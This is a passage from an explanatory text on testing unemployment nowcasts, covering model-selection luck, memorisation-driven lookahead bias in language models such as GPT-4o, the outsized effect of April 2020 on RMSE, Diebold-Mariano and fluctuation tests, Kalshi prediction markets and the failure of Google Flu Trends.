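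Choosing among models can also leak information. Gogas generated artificial series of 300 months in which the best possible forecast was no change, then trained ten machine-learning models on each and tested them on the last 60 months. The model that did best in those 60 months beat the no-change forecast in 32% of the series, purely by luck. Choosing the model using only the earlier months lowered this to between 21% and 25%. Also requiring the model's lead to be statistically significant lowered it to 1% or less.

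The same experiment shows why a close fit between forecasts and outcomes is weak evidence of skill. In over 90% of the series, the chosen model explained more than half of the variation in the test months, although it had no skill. Forecasts can easily follow a slow-moving series, but it is hard to make them more accurate than simply using the series' last value.

In Gogas's test on the actual US unemployment rate, one of the ten models had an RMSE 19% below that of the no-change forecast at twelve months ahead. But the model that looked best before the test period was 16% worse than no change. A test that allows for the search over ten models gave a p-value of 0.12, so luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about one time in eight.

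### Language models that have read the outcome

An economist can re-estimate a regression on data up to any chosen date, but a large language model's parameters reflect all of its training text, which runs up to a date called the knowledge cutoff. If that date is in 2023, the training text includes many statements that unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020. The model's "forecast" for that month therefore reveals little about how well it would forecast next month.

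Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested how much GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, remembers by giving it the name of a data series and a date and asking for the value. Its unemployment rates were wrong by an average of 0.03 percentage points for January 1990 to September 2023, and by 0.26 points for October 2023 to February 2025. Sampling error alone causes an average miss of about 0.11 points, so an error of 0.03 must come from memory.

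Telling the model to ignore later information does not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%, which is true of about half of all quarters. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% afterwards. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only about five of them.

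They also argue that such a test would be uninformative even if the model had done badly. The model may get an answer right through memory rather than skill, or get it wrong by imitating what forecasters believed at the time rather than by forecasting badly. The output is the same either way, so it can't be used to work out what a model that had not seen the outcome would have forecast. Further training to make a model forget has the same weakness, because the model may only have learned to withhold the information.

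Another remedy is masking, which removes names, dates and numbers from a text before the model reads it. GPT-4o still recognised a masked earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen and gave the correct quarter and year. A news article about an unnamed month of mass layoffs and closed restaurants would probably be at least as easy to date.

Memory can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasting, such as scoring sentiment. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing, which a model trained on text up to 2007 might label optimistic and a model trained on later text about the 2008 crisis might label negative. A sentiment index from the second model can seem to anticipate a recession because the model's training text covers it. The Reddit index of European unemployment, which used Llama 3 to label old posts, is open to this objection. Copying a name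 or a published figure out of a text is much safer, because later events don't change the right answer.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, offer a simple check of whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later knowledge. One prompt says that today is 15 May 2005, supplies the latest growth, inflation and interest rates, forbids any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt is identical except that it moves today's date, and therefore the forecast date, far beyond the model's release. A model that obeyed the instruction would have the same information both times and should give the same spread of answers. None of the models they tested did. This is strong evidence that the instruction doesn't work, though not quite proof that the models used remembered data, since a sensible forecaster might also trust knowledge from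 2002 less in a distant year than in 2005.

Eliseev and Seleznev describe a further problem they call context bias. For past dates, a model's training data includes background on policy measures, medical reports and public debates that is not in the prompt. The model lacks this background for the months after its release. Its past record could therefore overstate its future accuracy even if it recalled no statistics.

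The clearest evidence that memorized data can inflate test results comes from forecasts made in real time. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation before the figures came out. The forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date, although the model had matched standard benchmarks in simulated tests on past data. The study covers only inflation, but the same problem may affect unemployment forecasts, because unemployment figures are just as widely reported and GPT-4o remembers them better than GDP growth.

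Researchers have proposed three ways to deal with the problem:

- **Diagnose it.** *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a 2025 paper, develops a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. This doesn't remove the bias, but it can warn readers about a result.
- **Train models on dated text.** *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models that have read only text from before each forecast with models that have read later text as well, using headlines to predict share returns. Later text raised the average return in all the pairs reported, by about 10% for one model and 64% for another. The honest models are small, however. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes versions with up to 4 billion parameters whose language skills approach those of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023.
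- **Test only on figures that don't exist yet.** This is the method Zhao and colleagues used. As a check, they let their models continue predicting for five days after a release, and the predictions jumped to the official value. Web search can therefore leak an outcome even when the model's training text does not contain it.

Live testing is the most convincing of these methods but also the slowest, because the unemployment rate is published only once a month. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against the common compromise of reporting a long test on past data and adding a few months after the model's training cutoff as a check. So few months can miss even a large drop in accuracy after the cutoff, which would suggest that the model had remembered past results rather than predicted them.

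### How much one month can decide

The unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April, so a no-change forecast missed by 10.4 points. The square of that miss is about 108. In the 96-month test by Brave and colleagues, this month alone gives the no-change forecast an RMSE of

$$\sqrt{\frac{10.4^2}{96}}\approx 1.06$$

out of the 1.13 they report. April 2020 therefore accounts for 88% of the squared error, and the other 95 months have an RMSE of only about 0.39.

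A model can improve greatly on 1.13 without being any use in an ordinary month. Imagine one that halves the miss in April 2020 but has errors 50% larger than the no-change forecast in each of the other 95 months:

| | No-change forecast | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in April 2020 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| RMSE, other 95 months | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| RMSE, all 96 months | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| MAE, all 96 months | 0.30 | 0.34 |

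In a hypothetical example, a model's RMSE is 30% lower than the benchmark's, although its forecasts are worse in 95 of 96 months. Its MAE is higher than the benchmark's, which readers would not see in a study that reported only the RMSE.

The same jump also makes RMSEs hard to compare across studies, because it raises the RMSE more in a shorter test. Even if a no-change forecast were exactly right in every other month, the jump would give it an RMSE of 2.12 in a two-year test, 1.06 in the eight-year Chicago test and 0.76 in Gogas's 185-month test.

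Removing 2020 from the test solves only part of the problem, because early estimates are most valuable in a crisis. A good study reports errors with and without the crisis months, so readers can see, for example, that a model is no better than the benchmark in calm months but much better in a collapse, and decide whether it is worth using.

### Testing whether a lead is luck

The usual way to judge whether one forecast is really more accurate than another is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each month it takes the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors, then compares the average difference with its own standard error:

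$$d_t=e_{A,t}^2-e_{B,t}^2 \qquad\qquad DM=\frac{\bar d}{\text{standard error of }\bar d}$$

Here $e_{A,t}$ and $e_{B,t}$ are the errors of forecasts A and B in month $t$, and $\bar d$ is the average difference. A large positive test statistic means that B was better by more than month-to-month variation would explain. Researchers usually call B's advantage significant if the statistic is above about 1.65, or about 2 if they did not decide beforehand which forecast should be better. The test also works with absolute errors.

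In the basic version of this test, a lead that comes from a single month can't be statistically significant. Suppose A and B are equally accurate in 95 of 96 months, and B's squared error is lower by $D$ in the other. The average difference and its standard error are both $D/96$, so the test statistic is 1 whatever the size of $D$. If B's squared error is lower by $D$ in $k$ months and the two are equal in the rest, the statistic is roughly $\sqrt{k}$, so it takes about three such months to pass 1.65.

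This casts doubt on one of the Chicago results. Brave and colleagues report that the model's lead over the no-change forecast is significant, but the published RMSEs imply a basic test statistic of at most about 1.1 for squared error, because nearly all of the lead comes from April 2020. Their version of the test allows for correlation between neighbouring months, which presumably produced a much smaller standard error, so the result is less secure than it looks.

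An average over the whole test also hides when a model was better. Rolling errors show this by recalculating the MAE or RMSE over a moving window, such as the latest 24 months. A fluctuation test, which the economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed, calculates a version of the Diebold-Mariano statistic in each window and plots it over time. With dozens of windows, a few large values will appear by chance, so the threshold is higher than for a single test. The fluctuation test showed that the Chicago model's lead was limited to just under two years of the pandemic.

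A result that is not significant doesn't show that a model is useless. Gogas also simulated series in which the predictors explained 30% of the variation in the next month's change. With 60 test months, the useful model had a significant lead in only 36% of these series. When the predictors explained 5% of the variation, it had a significant lead in 5% of the series. Five years of monthly unemployment data are therefore too little to detect a modest improvement reliably, and most nowcasting studies offer at best a modest improvement in calm months.

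### Benchmarks in calm and in crisis

The no-change forecast is hard to beat in calm months, but in spring 2020 anyone following the news could beat it. The consensus forecast is a harder test in a crisis, because the forecasters behind it can already see jobless claims, Google Trends and ADP's figures. An alternative series can therefore easily beat a no-change forecast without adding any information beyond the consensus.

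Prediction markets provide a newer benchmark. On Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if, for example, the next unemployment rate is above 4.3%. If that contract costs 55 cents and the one for "above 4.4%" costs 25 cents, the market puts the chance of exactly 4.4% at about 30%. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, turned prices into forecasts in this way and compared those from the day of each release since 2022 with the Bloomberg consensus:

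| Unemployment forecast | MAE (points) | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.109 | 0.132 |
| Kalshi, average outcome | 0.117 | 0.136 |
| Kalshi, median outcome | 0.107 | 0.132 |
| Kalshi, most likely outcome | 0.107 | 0.135 |

None of the differences between the four forecasts is statistically significant. All four miss by about 0.11 points, roughly what sampling error alone would cause, so there was probably little more to predict in those years. Traders can also look up the consensus before they trade, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

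The consensus forecast had an RMSE of 0.72 in the Chicago test but 0.132 in the Kalshi comparison, which starts after the pandemic's extreme months. The lower error reflects that calmer period, not a fivefold improvement in forecasting. Kalshi's unemployment contracts date only from July 2021, so nobody knows how the market would behave in a recession.

Kalshi has two advantages over the consensus: its prices change throughout the month, and they give a probability for each outcome as well as a single number. Diercks and colleagues found these probabilities fairly accurate, although low unemployment rates occurred slightly more often than the prices implied, possibly because traders paid extra for contracts that pay out in bad times.

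### Google Flu Trends

A model can pass every fair test and still fail later because people change their behaviour or a company changes its service. The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008. It used searches to estimate the current number of flu-like illnesses in the United States, about two weeks before the official figures arrived from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many people took the service as proof that large private datasets would transform forecasting.

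David Lazer and colleagues examined why Google's flu estimates failed in *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and in early 2013 they were about twice the official figure. One cause was overfitting. Google had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some matches were bound to be coincidences, and terms related to winter in general could be mistaken for terms related to flu. Another cause was that Google kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which changed what people searched for even when their health had not changed.

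Lazer and colleagues also found that a simple forecast from the CDC's own delayed figures was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, and that combining the two was more accurate still. The search data did contain information, but they worked better as a supplement to the official series than as a replacement for it, which is how Google had used them.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) presents a model that corrects much of the error. ARGO combines past official flu figures with Google search data and re-estimates their weights each week using the latest two years of data. It was more accurate than every earlier model based on Google searches, including the last version of Google Flu Trends, even though it used only the lower-quality search data that Google makes public.

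A model estimated on a longer window of past data adapts more slowly when the relationship it measures changes. Suppose the effect of a search term on unemployment claims suddenly halves, and a researcher re-estimates the model every week. If the model uses only the latest two years of data, the estimated effect falls to about three quarters of its old value after one year and reaches the new value after two. If the window began ten years before the change and keeps growing, the estimate is still 92% of its old value after two years. The Michigan Twitter index had this problem because its window also kept growing.

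No choice of window protects against both a new crisis and a gradual change in habits. Rare events soon drop out of a short window. In March 2020 a two-year window contained only calm weeks, so models estimated on such weeks missed the surge in claims. The hurricane method avoids this conflict by estimating the link from old disasters, but it relies on the assumption that the link has not changed since.

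Re-estimating a model also requires official figures, so it would not have helped anyone nowcast unemployment for October 2025, which has no official rate.

### When access ends or habits change

Researchers can't re-estimate a model once its data are no longer available. The Michigan index drew on 19.3 billion Twitter posts, but in 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data, including a programme that had let academics collect millions of posts a month. Its basic paid plan then offered 10,000 posts a month for $100. Lee and colleagues estimate that about one post in 10,000 discloses unemployment, so this plan would supply roughly one disclosure a month.

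Google can also limit what researchers see. Its Trending Now page lists fast-rising searches in 125 countries, but only for the last seven days. Urman and colleagues have saved the lists daily since November 2024 for others to study. They lost about 14 days of data to server failures, mostly in September 2025, and cannot recover those days from Google. This is another reason for nowcasters to follow Hal Varian's advice and save every download.

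People can also now put questions to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT instead of a search engine. Someone who has just lost a job might ask an assistant how to claim benefits, and Google Trends would not record the question. The Google Trends index measures a term's share of all searches, so it would not change if every kind of search moved to assistants at the same rate. But if a fifth of searches about benefits moved and only a tenth of all searches did, the index for benefits searches would fall by about 11% (0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89) with no change in layoffs.

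Google Trends can't show how far this has gone, because it publishes shares of searches, not counts. A gradual shift would be hard to tell from an improving labour market, and a model that treated the shift as an improvement would underestimate claims week after week, much as Google Flu Trends overestimated flu.

The Chicago Fed last checked the link between Google searches and unemployment claims using Hurricane Ian, which hit two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Repeating the calculation for Hurricane Helene, which hit the south-eastern United States in September 2024, would show whether people who lose their jobs still search Google as often.
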